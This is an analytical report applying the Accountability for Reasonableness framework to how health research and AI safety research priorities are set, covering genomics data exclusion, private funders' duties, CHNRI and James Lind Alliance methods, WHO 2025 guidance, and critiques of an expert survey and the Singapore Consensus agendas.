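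*Don't Ignore Genetic Data from Minority Populations* (2020), by Charles Dupras and three colleagues, gives a partial answer from genomics. They looked at 58 genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease. All 58 had used a large British or American database, but 45 left out the data from minority groups, and 31 of those gave no justification. The data were already there, so the researchers who ran those studies had chosen not to use them. As a result, people in the excluded groups can be less sure that the findings apply to them.

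In *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, Dupras and colleagues apply the four conditions to this choice. Researchers would have to state which data they excluded and why. Convenience might not be a good enough reason, but researchers could acceptably exclude data because an Indigenous community had not approved the study, or because nobody had validated the method for that population. Four existing gatekeepers would check the reasons: funders, ethics boards, data access committees, and scientific journals. Reviewers would normally ask for changes instead of rejecting a paper, and the researchers could argue back.

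The proposal makes enforcement look much more practical, since researchers already need the gatekeepers' approval. It does less for appeals, because researchers who left people out can defend themselves, but the people they left out have no comparable way to object. It also relies on expert reviewers in the field to judge which reasons are acceptable, although Dupras and his co-authors want other groups to inform them. They admit that A4R offers little guidance on how to involve marginalized people, and that participation could become tokenistic. They suggest that each research community keep a list of valid and invalid reasons, and they mention artificial intelligence as another field where the approach could help with biased and unrepresentative data.

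Excluding data is easier to police than neglecting a topic. An outsider can compare a published paper with the database and see who is missing, but a study that nobody funded leaves no paper to check. Journals could still require researchers who publish a ranking to explain how they chose their experts and reached their scores, but they couldn't make a charity explain why it ignored the result.

Funders have started to accept some common standards. GloPID-R, a network of funders that concentrates on emerging infectious diseases, contributed to WHO guidance on the ethics of setting health research priorities (GloPID-R, *WHO Releases New Guidance on the Ethics of Health Research Priority Setting*, 2025). *The imperative to embed ethics in health research priority-setting* (Millum, Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the guidance as asking for procedures that are accountable, transparent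 and inclusive, with effort proportional to what is at stake. It also reports that many funders don't disclose how they choose their priorities. Such guidance might become voluntary regulation if funders let outsiders enforce it.

### Do private funders owe anyone a fair process?

Most of the money for health research comes from outside government. Pierson and Millum estimate that companies spend more than $128 billion a year on it, governments about $64 billion and nonprofit organizations about $21 billion. If private funders may spend as they choose, A4R applies to only a minority of this funding.

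The philosopher Danielle Wenner argues that "all individuals have standing to claim a voice in biomedical research priorities", including those of private companies. She bases this on Rawls's idea of the basic structure, the major institutions that shape people's prospects in life and that they cannot avoid. Clinical research helps determine which treatments a health system can offer, and nobody can opt out of its effects. Millum and colleagues quote Wenner's conclusion in their 2024 review.

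Wenner's argument is convincing about research as a whole, since what scientists studied ten years ago limits what any doctor can now do for Elena. Its implications for a single funder are less clear, because a family that gives $50,000 to a cancer laboratory barely affects the basic structure. Perhaps justice requires governments to correct the overall pattern by funding what others neglect, but does not require every donor to consult the public.

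Pierson and Millum start from the duties of each funder. All funders have general duties of justice and beneficence, and they may also have special duties to particular groups because of the kind of organization they are or something they have done. For example, Michigan supplied the city of Flint with water containing lead. If the state does not fully compensate the residents in other ways, state officials who fund health research should favour projects that might help the exposed children. Where no special duty applies, Pierson and Millum think funders should support the research with the greatest social value, which depends on its expected benefits and on how badly off the beneficiaries are.

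A nonprofit should look for the most valuable research within its mission. The American Heart Association raises money to fight heart disease and stroke, so it has no duty to pay for the protein study. Plough (2018), in *Aligning Research Priorities to Improve Equity*, writes from a grant-maker's side about balancing an organization's mission against society's wider need for knowledge. Pierson and Millum allow companies to seek a reasonable profit, but not by exploiting market failures. By that standard, the drug company in Elena's case could probably defend its refusal by showing that too few patients would ever buy the treatment. Wenner would still want those patients to have a voice.

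The philosopher Douglas MacKay objects that donors have more freedom than this. A person may give to breast cancer research instead of lung cancer research without having to show that it does more good. He sees no clear reason why she and her friends would lose that freedom if they set up a foundation to do the same thing. Millum and Pierson reply that governments support such organizations with tax breaks and protection from liability, and that only a contribution to social justice can justify this support. They concede that their view needs more work.

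The tax breaks that private research funders receive often go to opera houses and churches too, and few people think those must justify each choice to the public. A government might also subsidize giving because it wants donors to choose differently from officials. And the argument from tax breaks wouldn't apply to a rich donor who claimed no tax relief, however much influence she had. Pierson and Millum's other argument would still apply to her. They say that health research matters too much to people's human rights for private funders to have as much discretion over it as they have over other goods. But both arguments concern which research a funder should support, and neither establishes that it must publish reasons or hear appeals.

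Political theorists who write about philanthropy have paid more attention to power. Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations use private wealth to influence public life, with a tax subsidy and very little accountability. He still defends a role for them, partly because they can pay for slow and risky experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. This is a reason not to make every funder win broad agreement before it acts, since a large panel might rank a long shot like the protein study 31st. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), worries that philanthropy can be paternalistic and can undermine equality between citizens even when it does good. On her view, a foundation's control over Elena's prospects could be objectionable even if it chose excellent projects.

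Daniels and Sabin first wrote A4R for private insurers, so being private doesn't by itself exempt a foundation. But Elena has a claim on her insurer that she doesn't have on a foundation. She paid premiums into a common fund, and the insurer promised her care in return. When it refuses her, it is dividing money that she helped to provide. A foundation's founder was free to spend the money on something else. If the insurer owes Elena reasons because she paid premiums, the precedent covers only people who have paid.

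The premiums can't be the whole explanation, because paying for a haircut doesn't entitle a customer to a public account of the barber's priorities. Daniels also objected that insurers controlled something people needed and that many members had no real alternative. Some research funders have similar control. If one foundation provides most of the money for research on Elena's disease, its choices largely determine which treatments she might be offered, and she can't switch to another foundation. The case for applying A4R is therefore much stronger for a funder that dominates a field than for a small donor among many.

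Even a dominant foundation could meet the publicity and relevance conditions without giving up much freedom. It could cite its mission as a reason, since a person with heart disease can accept that a muscle charity spends its money on muscle disease. It would still have to explain why it chose one muscle project over another. Appeals and enforcement would limit its freedom more, because they let outsiders reopen decisions about money they have no prior claim to. The foundation could still promise to reconsider a topic whenever someone brings new evidence. That would have given the laboratory a second chance, and it would cost far less than a hearing for every rejected applicant.

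## How well do health research exercises meet the conditions?

*A review of selected research priority setting processes at national level* (Tomlinson, Chopra and colleagues, 2011) assesses nine national exercises in eight low- and middle-income countries. South Africa ran two of them, and Argentina, Brazil, Cameroon, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru and the Philippines ran one each. The review draws on a literature search and on presentations from a 2008 World Health Organization (WHO) workshop in Geneva on methods for setting health research priorities.

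They looked at whether the organizers had documented the process and published their reasons, whether a wide range of stakeholders had taken part, whether there was a way to revise decisions and settle disputes, and whether leaders had made sure that all this happened. These criteria resemble A4R's conditions, but they require stakeholders to take part, which Daniels does not, and they allow leaders to supervise themselves, which would not satisfy A4R's enforcement condition.

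### Nine exercises without appeals

None of the nine exercises had a working appeals process. Cameroon's organizers had made one an objective but had no plan for creating it. Most countries had also held their exercise only once, so critics had no later round in which to raise objections. Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that no country met the revision condition or the enforcement condition.

Malaysia and Brazil met the conditions best. Malaysia's health ministry set up a website that gave the timetable and explained how it had chosen the stakeholders. Malaysia was also the only country to repeat its exercise, and its rolling five-year plan came closest to a process for revision. But the ministry consulted mostly experts and health managers, with little involvement from patients and the public.

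Brazil's exercise involved far more people. Romero and Quental (2014) report in *Research for better health* that 510 professionals from five regions wrote the first draft of the agenda, which the health ministry put online for 45 days of public comment. Municipal, state and national conferences followed, and the national conference approved the agenda in 2004 with 431 delegates present. Anyone could object to the draft before the national conference approved it, but they had no way to appeal afterwards.

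Tomlinson and colleagues note that these two countries also had the most senior leaders in charge. That may have helped, but a ministry's involvement was not enough on its own, because they gave a much lower rating to the exercise led by Pakistan's health ministry. The choice of method doesn't explain the difference either. Malaysia, Pakistan and Argentina all used the Combined Approach Matrix, a table in which experts record what they know about a disease's burden, causes, existing treatments and current spending. The organizers still have to decide who sets the priorities, and only Malaysia's organizers brought in a broad group.

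The grades are rough. For example, Tomlinson and colleagues recorded no stakeholder involvement in Pakistan, but also described a national seminar there with ministries, universities, companies and NGOs. Many countries had left few records, which fails the publicity condition, but some of their exercises may have been better in other respects than they looked.

Outside South Africa, the exercises produced broad disease categories instead of research questions, which makes their rankings hard to use and hard to contest. If a ministry names "heart disease" as a priority, a funder can claim that almost any cardiology grant fits, and a patient can't tell which studies the ministry wanted. This observation seems correct, but the exception was a South African exercise that Tomlinson himself had led, using a method that one of his co-authors, Igor Rudan, had developed.

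### Has anything improved since?

All of this evidence dates from 2008 or earlier, and later audits are narrower. Romero and Quental applied the four conditions to three exercises in Panama between 2006 and 2011. They judged that all three met the relevance condition, none met the publicity condition, and none fully met the enforcement condition. The first and third allowed for revision.

Some of these grades depend on how Romero and Quental interpreted the conditions. They counted an exercise as meeting the relevance condition if its organizers relied on evidence, principles or criteria. In the first exercise, six researchers set the priorities, and five of them worked at the Gorgas institute, one of Panama's two leading centres of health research. They studied the country's disease statistics, but one of their nine themes was strengthening the institute's own leadership. A fair-minded person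 might agree that Panama needed a strong research institute but object to the institute's own staff making that case.

Romero and Quental judged publicity by whether public discussion had taken place before the government approved each agenda. A4R usually requires instead that people can read the decision and the reasons for it. The government had posted the plans on its website, so it may have met part of that condition. In the first case, the revision happened because outside evaluators told the government halfway through the plan that it needed a more systematic exercise. That led to a workshop with 65 participants, but 25 came from the health ministry and only one from an NGO. Panama therefore had a way to find mistakes, but the people affected could not start the process themselves.

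*Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens*, published in 2026, examines 13 documents that address which pathogens researchers should study to prepare for emergencies. It compares them with WHO's *A systematic approach for undertaking a research priority-setting exercise* (2020), a guide for the organization's own staff, which divides an exercise into planning, implementation, publication, and monitoring and evaluation. Every document stated its objectives and involved stakeholders in some way. None reported a plan for evaluating the exercise or monitoring its effects, and none described its methods clearly enough for anyone to repeat them. The organizers may have covered these points in internal documents, but those don't help outsiders check the result.

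Nobody appears to have repeated the survey by Tomlinson and colleagues, so it is hard to know whether national exercises have improved on average. *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they have. It reports that organizers still struggle to revise their priorities, include people who are hard to reach and find out whether a ranking has changed what funders pay for.

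### Scoring by experts

Published methods give organizers a procedure, so a good method could build in some of the four conditions. One of the most popular is the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. In a review by Yoshida, which Millum and colleagues cite, 26% of 165 exercises published between 2001 and 2014 used it. Another 24% used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. Many organizers use no published method. A separate review found 2,145 research priorities in WHO headquarters documents from 2002 to 2017, and only 30 came from CHNRI exercises.

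Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, describes how it works:

1. The organizers define the context, which includes the place, the population, the health problem, how soon the research should pay off and how much risk is acceptable.
2. Dozens of experts, usually researchers, each propose several ideas. The organizers merge similar ones into a single list.
3. The experts judge every idea against each criterion by answering yes or no. Some exercises also allow an "informed maybe", and experts can leave a question blank if they don't know enough to answer it.
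4. The organizers turn the answers into a score between 0 and 100% for each criterion and average these to get the idea's overall score. They can also ask funders, patients or the public to give some criteria more weight.

The standard criteria are whether researchers could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention, whether health services could deliver and afford it, how much disease it could prevent, and how it would affect equity.

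Suppose the academic society that ranked Elena's protein study 31st runs a new exercise with 50 experts. To keep the arithmetic short, this example scores studies on only two criteria, answerability and equity. Study A would compare two drugs in large city hospitals. Forty-five experts think researchers could answer its question, but only 20 think the result would reduce inequity. Study B would test a way for rural clinics to diagnose muscle disease earlier. Only 30 experts think researchers could answer its question, but 40 think the result would reduce inequity.

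| | Answerability | Equity | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | **0.75** |
| Study B | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.70** | 0.66 |

With equal weights, B comes first. If the society gives answerability a weight of 0.7 and equity 0.3, A comes first, even though the experts' answers haven't changed. The order switches when the weight on answerability passes 4/7, or about 57%. Expertise in muscle disease doesn't settle whether the weight should be above or below that, because the choice depends on how much a likely answer matters compared with a fairer distribution of benefits.

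A society that uses a simple average is also choosing weights. Under the five standard criteria, equity counts for 20% of the overall score. Rudan describes exercises funded by the Gates Foundation that added four more criteria, including low development cost and acceptability to health workers. If all nine count equally, equity's share falls to about 11%. Organizers might add these criteria for practical reasons without noticing that they have reduced the weight on equity.

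As in multi-criteria decision analysis, a high score on one criterion can make up for a very low score on another. If every expert thought a study was impossible to carry out but very good for equity, it would score 0 for feasibility and 1 for equity, averaging 0.5. Multiplying the scores would give 0, which seems more sensible because an impossible study can't help anyone.

The organizers make other value judgments before the experts score anything. In 37 of the first 50 CHNRI exercises, they wanted results within ten years. Rudan reports that when treatments already existed but few people received them, research on delivering them usually ranked highest. Exercises that looked 20 or 30 years ahead favoured discovery research more. A ten-year limit would probably have counted against the protein study whatever weights the society chose, because its main benefit would have come later.

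Rudan cites experiments he ran with Yoshida to defend relying on experts. They asked about 200 people with expertise in one field questions with exact numerical answers. The average of the group's answers was close to the truth in their own field but badly wrong in an unfamiliar one. Simulations with data from completed exercises also suggested that rankings change little once about 45 to 55 experts have scored.

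This is decent evidence for asking muscle researchers whether a muscle study is feasible, but weaker evidence for asking them what a future study will achieve, because nobody yet knows the right answer. It doesn't support leaving the weights to experts, because there is no exact number for how much equity should count. The ranking may also be stable only because the experts resemble one another, so adding 50 patients might change the order even if adding 50 more professors would not.

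The method meets the publicity condition fairly well. Organizers can publish the criteria, the weights and every score, and in the South African exercise the individual experts' scores were available. But a score is an incomplete reason. Study A's 0.4 for equity shows that 30 experts did not expect the study to reduce inequity, but it doesn't explain why.

On Daniels's view, CHNRI can meet the relevance condition because fair-minded people could accept its standard criteria as relevant. It does worse if the condition also requires stakeholders to take part. Patients can influence only the weights, if the organizers ask them at all, and they can't add questions. The method's advantage is that experts score separately, so a famous professor can't dominate a meeting.

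The standard steps include no way to appeal. Organizers can repeat an exercise, as one group did with WHO's priorities for childhood diarrhoea, but nothing requires them to. The steps also don't provide for an outsider to check whether the organizers followed the method, or for anyone to make them correct a breach.

### Agreement among patients, carers and clinicians

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, gives researchers much less control. Its Priority Setting Partnerships bring together patients, carers and clinicians. They exclude drug companies, as well as researchers who are not also patients, carers or clinicians.

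Millum and colleagues describe its steps. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, with an adviser from the Alliance, collects unanswered questions from treatment guidelines, research reviews and surveys. It removes duplicates, questions outside its scope and questions that research has already answered, which usually leaves 60 to 70. A second survey reduces these to 20 or 30. Then 12 to 30 people discuss them in small groups at a workshop and agree on a top ten.

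In the second survey, patients and carers as a group carry the same weight as clinicians, which can change the result when one group is much larger. Suppose 400 clinicians and 100 patients and carers answer a survey about Elena's disease. A question about drug doses gets support from 60% of the clinicians and 10% of the patients and carers, while a question about breathing support at home gets 30% and 80%. If the steering group counts every vote equally, the drug question wins by 250 votes to 200. If it averages the two groups' percentages, the breathing question wins by 55% to 35%.

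Patients therefore have much more influence under the Alliance's method than under CHNRI. They can propose questions, help to run the process and share in the final decision, which comes closer to what Pratt and her colleagues mean by deep inclusion. If the relevance condition requires stakeholders to take part, the Alliance's method meets it better.

However, the Alliance's method makes the reasons for a ranking harder to see, because participants don't have to score the questions against fixed criteria. Two people can agree on the same top ten even if one cares about how many people a symptom affects and the other about how frightening it is. Readers can see that breathing support came third, but not why, unless the organizers also publish an account of the discussion. Leaving out researchers removes one source of self-interest, but it may also mean that nobody at the workshop knows whether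 a study could answer a question. The Alliance partly avoids this problem by treating the top ten as important areas for research, which researchers then have to turn into specific studies.

Differences in power can also affect a workshop more easily than a set of separate scores. *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* reports that critics of priority setting complain most often about the influence of the most powerful person in the room. The Alliance's adviser could reduce this influence by making sure quieter people speak. The adviser also comes closer to enforcement than anything in CHNRI, because the adviser is from outside the partnership and can see how it is working. This amounts to voluntary regulation only if the Alliance can act against a partnership that breaks the rules, such as by refusing to endorse its top ten.

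Like CHNRI, the method has no step for appeals. If a patient's question ranked eleventh, just outside the top ten, it would be reconsidered only if someone ran another partnership, perhaps a few years later.

### Appeals against reviews and appeals against agendas

Appeals do exist elsewhere in research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets grant applicants appeal the scientific review of their applications. The applicant has to show that reviewers were biased, had a conflict of interest, lacked the necessary expertise or made factual errors that could have substantially changed the outcome. Disagreeing with the reviewers' scientific judgement is not enough. If NIH staff can't resolve the matter with the applicant, an advisory council considers it. An applicant who wins gets a new review but no guarantee of funding.

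The laboratory that wanted to study Elena's protein could have used this procedure if one of its reviewers had worked for a competitor, but not to argue that NIH gives rare muscle diseases too little money. Elena herself could not have used it. A4R's revision condition would also let people challenge the priorities that the reviewers apply.

One reason for the difference is that a grant review is easier to reopen than an agenda. A grant review has an applicant with an obvious grievance, a single decision and a simple remedy. An agenda affects thousands of people, and moving one topic up means moving another down. Tomlinson and colleagues want a process that reduces hostility and avoids creating winners and losers, which may be unrealistic with a fixed budget. They also ask for a forum for different views and explicit ways to revise priorities when new arguments appear, which are easier to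 provide.

CHNRI's scores would make such revisions quite practical. Suppose the society's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 put Study A first, and a rural doctor then sends in evidence that a cheap new test makes Study B much easier to carry out. The society could ask the same experts the answerability question again. If 37 of them now say yes instead of 30, B's overall score rises to about 0.76, ahead of A's. The society could publish the evidence and both results with little effort.

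If the doctor objected to the weights instead, new evidence wouldn't resolve the objection. The society would have to go back to whoever set the weights and explain why it kept or changed them.

### What enforcement means for a ranking

Studies of research priorities tend not to distinguish between two meanings of enforcement. In A4R, enforcement means checking the decision-maker's process. Tomlinson and colleagues also use the word for making sure that funders act on the priorities. An exercise could pass every check on its process without affecting spending, or a government could force every funder to follow a ranking it wrote in secret.

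Organizers often can't tell whether a ranking has influenced funders, which *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* describes as perhaps the most important problem with current methods. A funder may have good grounds for rejecting even a fair ranking, for instance if nobody has proposed a competent study of the top question. But if the funder doesn't explicitly consider whether proposals fit the priorities, it never has to explain why it set the ranking aside, and the patients who spent a day agreeing on the ranking can't find out whether their work made any difference.

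An experiment with funders at a WHO meeting in 2009 suggests why rankings and budgets might diverge. Rudan reports that the organizers presented 50 research priorities, the top 5% of all ideas submitted to CHNRI exercises on the main causes of child deaths. Sixteen representatives of funding agencies anonymously ranked them by how likely their agencies were to pay for them, then divided an imaginary $100 among them. The average sum for a priority ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. The funders' preferences often differed from those of researchers and other stakeholders, and between types of funder. The representatives did not speak officially for their agencies and were not obliged to fund anything.

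As a remedy, Rudan suggests involving funders early and adding "attractiveness to funders" as a criterion. Funders would probably follow the resulting rankings more often, but partly because the rankings had moved towards what they already wanted to fund. That would make the rankings less useful as independent advice. A funder could instead promise to read relevant rankings and publish a short explanation whenever it departs from one. It would still be free to decide, and outsiders could check its explanations.

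### WHO's 2025 guidance

The current international standard is WHO's guidance on the ethics of health research priority setting, which it published in 2025 with a casebook of examples. In a statement of June 2026, Millum and colleagues, some of whom helped to write the guidance, summarize its four principles:

- Optimize social value, by considering how likely the research is to succeed, how much good it could do and whether it would reduce inequity.
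- Respect special obligations, such as those of a government to its residents or of researchers to the communities where they work.
- Assess risks to people who would not benefit from the research, and to animals. This includes environmental damage and research that others could misuse.
- Follow fair procedures, which means that the process should be accountable, transparent and inclusive.

The guidance therefore covers more than A4R does. Three of its principles concern which research to choose, and they could rule out some priorities however fairly a panel had reached them. This resembles Rid's repair of A4R. The guidance still requires judgement because, as Pratt and colleagues describe it, organizers may trade one principle off against another if they have justifiable reasons. A panel choosing between Study A and Study B would have to decide how much equity should count.

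On procedure, transparency roughly matches the publicity condition. Inclusiveness goes further than Daniels would require, because organizers must consider at each stage who should take part and whether those people can speak and be heard. But according to Pratt and colleagues, the guidance lets funders decide which grant panel members have a say in the final decision. A funder could therefore invite patients to every meeting without giving them a vote.

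Appeals and enforcement are much less prominent. Neither the 2026 statement nor the account by Pratt and colleagues mentions a right to challenge a priority after an exercise has ended, or an outside body that checks organizers' conduct. "Accountable" could cover both, or it could mean only that a funder reports what it did. A funder that dislikes being challenged has an incentive to choose the narrower reading.

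The form of the guidance makes strict enforcement unlikely. University of Pretoria's *WHO Launches New Ethical Guidance on Health Research Priority Setting* (2025) describes it as a "living document" that people can adapt to their circumstances, and says WHO did not intend a rigid protocol. The guidance addresses funders, governments, universities, individual researchers and patients' groups, and one set of detailed rules is unlikely to suit them all. This flexibility makes a breach harder to identify. If a charity publishes its priorities without explaining them, it can say that it adapted the guidance to a small budget, and somebody would need the authority to reject that explanation.

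## Which conditions do published rankings of AI safety research meet?

A funder choosing between research on detecting deception in future models and a study of injuries from current systems will get different advice from different experts. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks evaluating deception third out of 76 research topics. It does not rank the injury study because it leaves out policy research and studies of how AI and society affect each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of research. It calls for better tests of models that hide their faults and for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, but does not rank one above the other.

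The survey and the Singapore document are both advisory. The first is a ranking exercise, and the second is a consensus agenda, a list of topics that a group of experts agrees are worth pursuing.

### How the experts made their lists

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published the survey, and three of its eight authors worked there. The acknowledgements list no funder. O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list of research topics from recent literature and revised it after consulting about 15 experts, ending with 105 topics in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mostly those whose papers they had used as examples of the topics, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked in academia, and only one gave government as their main affiliation.

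Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated topics from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed with two statements:

- Importance: solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

A topic's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the highest possible score is 25. Some of the results, with the number of ratings in brackets, were:

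| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception and related behaviour | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
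| 44 | Controlling access to a model's weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The experts favoured practical testing and monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues count six topics about tests for dangerous capabilities among the top ten. The theory of deep learning ranked near the bottom.

The Singapore agendas came out of conferences. For the first, in April 2025, a planning committee of eight academics drafted a text from the International AI Safety Report and from existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented in several rounds, in writing and in person. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems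 and controlling systems after deployment.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The steering committee now had 14 members, including one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Casper and colleagues updated the text and identified the most urgent research in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety. Neither edition's account of its process states who paid for the work.

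O'Brien and colleagues told their respondents that the survey was meant "to guide funders". The 2025 agenda calls for faster investment in research but is not addressed specifically to funders. Casper and colleagues hope that their agenda will "inform research funding".

### The grades

The grades below are an interpretation of what each document reveals about its own process, and do not come from a published audit. "Not met" means the document shows that the process did not meet the condition. "Not reported" means the document does not give enough information to tell. Revision and appeals have separate rows because organizers can update a list without letting anyone challenge it.

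| | O'Brien and colleagues | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Relevance | Partly met | Not reported | Partly met |
| Revision | Not met | Partly met | Not reported |
| Appeals | Not met | Not reported | Not reported |
| Enforcement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Scores and reasons

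O'Brien and colleagues publish enough for an outsider to check their ranking. They give the average scores and number of ratings for all 76 ranked topics, and list the 29 topics they dropped in an appendix.

Because the scores are published, readers can spot an apparent mistake. They write that their list of the 15 most promising topics includes only those averaging at least 4 on both measures, but two topics on the list average below 4 on tractability, one of them at 3.5. Applying the stated rule to the published scores also gives exactly 15 topics, but with two others in their place. A funder who read only the published list would therefore miss a topic on transparency and communication protocols and another called "pluralistic value alignment", which is about AI systems that can accommodate several sets of values.

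Some of the advice to funders is also hard to trace to the scores. O'Brien and colleagues recommend paying for "scalable oversight tools" as highly promising, yet the five topics in their scalable oversight category rank between 32nd and 69th. Perhaps they mean the monitoring of AI agents, which ranks fourth but belongs to another category. They describe tests for dangerous capabilities as short of money, but the survey did not measure current spending, and only five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck.

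Readers learn much less about why the experts gave these scores. The form invited comments on obstacles, missing topics and ways to measure progress, but did not ask respondents to justify each rating. O'Brien and colleagues discuss only four topics in detail, and there they mostly give their own arguments rather than the experts'. They leave later studies to "delve deeper into the reasoning behind expert assessments". The survey therefore only partly meets the publicity condition.

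The Singapore agendas have the opposite weakness, because they give reasons for their topics but don't rank them. Casper and colleagues explain what is at stake in each policy area. They argue, for example, that society has to prepare for misuse of models that anyone can download, because releasing a model's weights is irreversible. This is a good reason to include the topic, but a funder can't use it to decide whether the topic should come before child safety.

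On SCAI's web page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organizers of the 2025 conference called for research areas that were both widely valued and "prioritised". *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article written from the host country's perspective, describes the result as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts. That seems too strong, because the account of the 2025 process mentions comments on a draft but no vote or scoring, and so does not show whether the participants agreed on an order. A year later, Casper and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that "Not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize the research objectives outlined here."

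That sentence determines the 2026 agenda's grade for publicity. The agenda's conclusion does not describe the competing rankings, so a funder can't tell whether the experts split evenly or only two people objected. Under a rule that Voorhoeve and colleagues mention for health financing, the majority and the minority would each have published their reasons.

Quoting people anonymously is another way to make reasons public. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) and the French AI safety centre CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries for a white paper on investment in AI safety research, and quote them without names. Researchers may speak more frankly about funders they depend on if they aren't named. But readers can't tell whether a person who calls a topic neglected also works on it.

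### Which reasons count

Fair-minded people could probably accept importance and tractability as relevant criteria, since a funder ought to care how much harm the research might prevent and whether its money would help. They might still object to how O'Brien and colleagues defined the two criteria.

The definition of severe harm, with its thresholds of 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, is one example. A hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants might fall below both thresholds, and so might a chatbot that contributed to 20 deaths. O'Brien and colleagues chose the thresholds to be concrete and understandable to experts from different backgrounds, which is sensible for a survey. But that choice also partly settled the old question of how to compare a few very large harms with many smaller ones, and the respondents had no say in it.

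MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a broader measure. Its experts estimated the severity of harm in ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization the most severe risks. The paper ranks risks rather than research topics, so a funder could not use the result on its own, since a lesser risk might have a cheap solution when a grave one may have no promising project.

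The definition of tractability matters just as much. Controlling access to a model's weights ties for third on importance but ranks 44th overall, because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. A government with $500 million might reasonably want a different order. O'Brien and colleagues recognize this and list nine important but difficult topics separately. In *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the AI security company Irregular announces an agenda written with the research organization RAND and others. It lists the ten most important priorities separately from the ten most cost-effective, which leaves funders to decide how to weigh importance against cost. The most cost-effective priorities are mainly shared resources and procedures, while the most important tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research.

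Multiplying the two averages also makes the promise score look more precise than it is. The ratings measure agreement with a statement, not the amount of harm prevented. A respondent who is sure that a topic would reduce the risk by a modest but significant amount can answer 5. She may answer 3 for a topic that she thinks would probably fail but might avert a catastrophe, even though its expected benefit could be larger. The ranking may therefore undervalue research that is unlikely to succeed but would prevent great harm if it did.

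The small number of raters is another problem. Rudan's simulations for health exercises suggested that a ranking needs about 45 to 55 raters to stabilize, but no topic in O'Brien and colleagues' survey received more than 16 ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all gave it the maximum score of 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average importance would have dropped to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.1, level with the topic in fifth place.

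Those few raters were often judging their own fields, because O'Brien and colleagues had recruited specialists and asked them to rate only what they knew. This avoids asking a cryptographer to rate work on biological weapons, which she may know little about. But if specialists think highly of their own topics, the ranking partly reflects each group's enthusiasm. The answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias.

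The survey's grade for relevance depends mostly on the 29 topics without a rank. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every topic that had two or fewer ratings on either measure, because of "insufficient data for meaningful statistical interpretation". That removed every topic on fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. They had tried to prevent this by spreading their invitations fairly evenly and approaching 45 more experts in thinly covered categories, and it was reasonable not to publish an average of two ratings. But a lack of ratings is not evidence of whether a topic deserves money, and readers can easily mistake it for a low score. O'Brien and colleagues blur the difference themselves when they place all the topics on interactions between AI agents in the top 30 "out of 105 total", although only 76 topics have a rank.

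One of the dropped topics was testing how well AI systems can automate AI research. By 2026 Casper and colleagues were calling for ways to measure this automation, because developers had begun using AI throughout their own work, including safety oversight. Another dropped topic was how to prevent AI from concentrating power. A funder who looked for it in the ranking could not tell whether experts considered it hopeless or had skipped the question.

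The Singapore agendas included topics on the basis of agreement. The 2025 Singapore Consensus was "designed to synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Agreement among experts is some evidence that a topic is worthwhile, but it isn't a reason to fund the topic. The 2025 edition explains why individual topics matter, but it doesn't report which grounds the committee used to choose among the many proposals it started with, so its grade for relevance is "not reported". The 2026 edition does better because it ties its most urgent topics to recent events, such as the growth in cyberattacks and in sexual images made with AI.

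Both editions also highlight "areas of mutual interest", meaning research on which rival companies and countries can cooperate without giving up much. Mutual interest is relevant to whether cooperation is feasible, but it would be a poor reason for ranking a topic higher, since research that embarrasses developers may be just as valuable to the public. Staff of several leading AI developers took part in both conferences, and neither account of the process describes how the organizers handled conflicts of interest.

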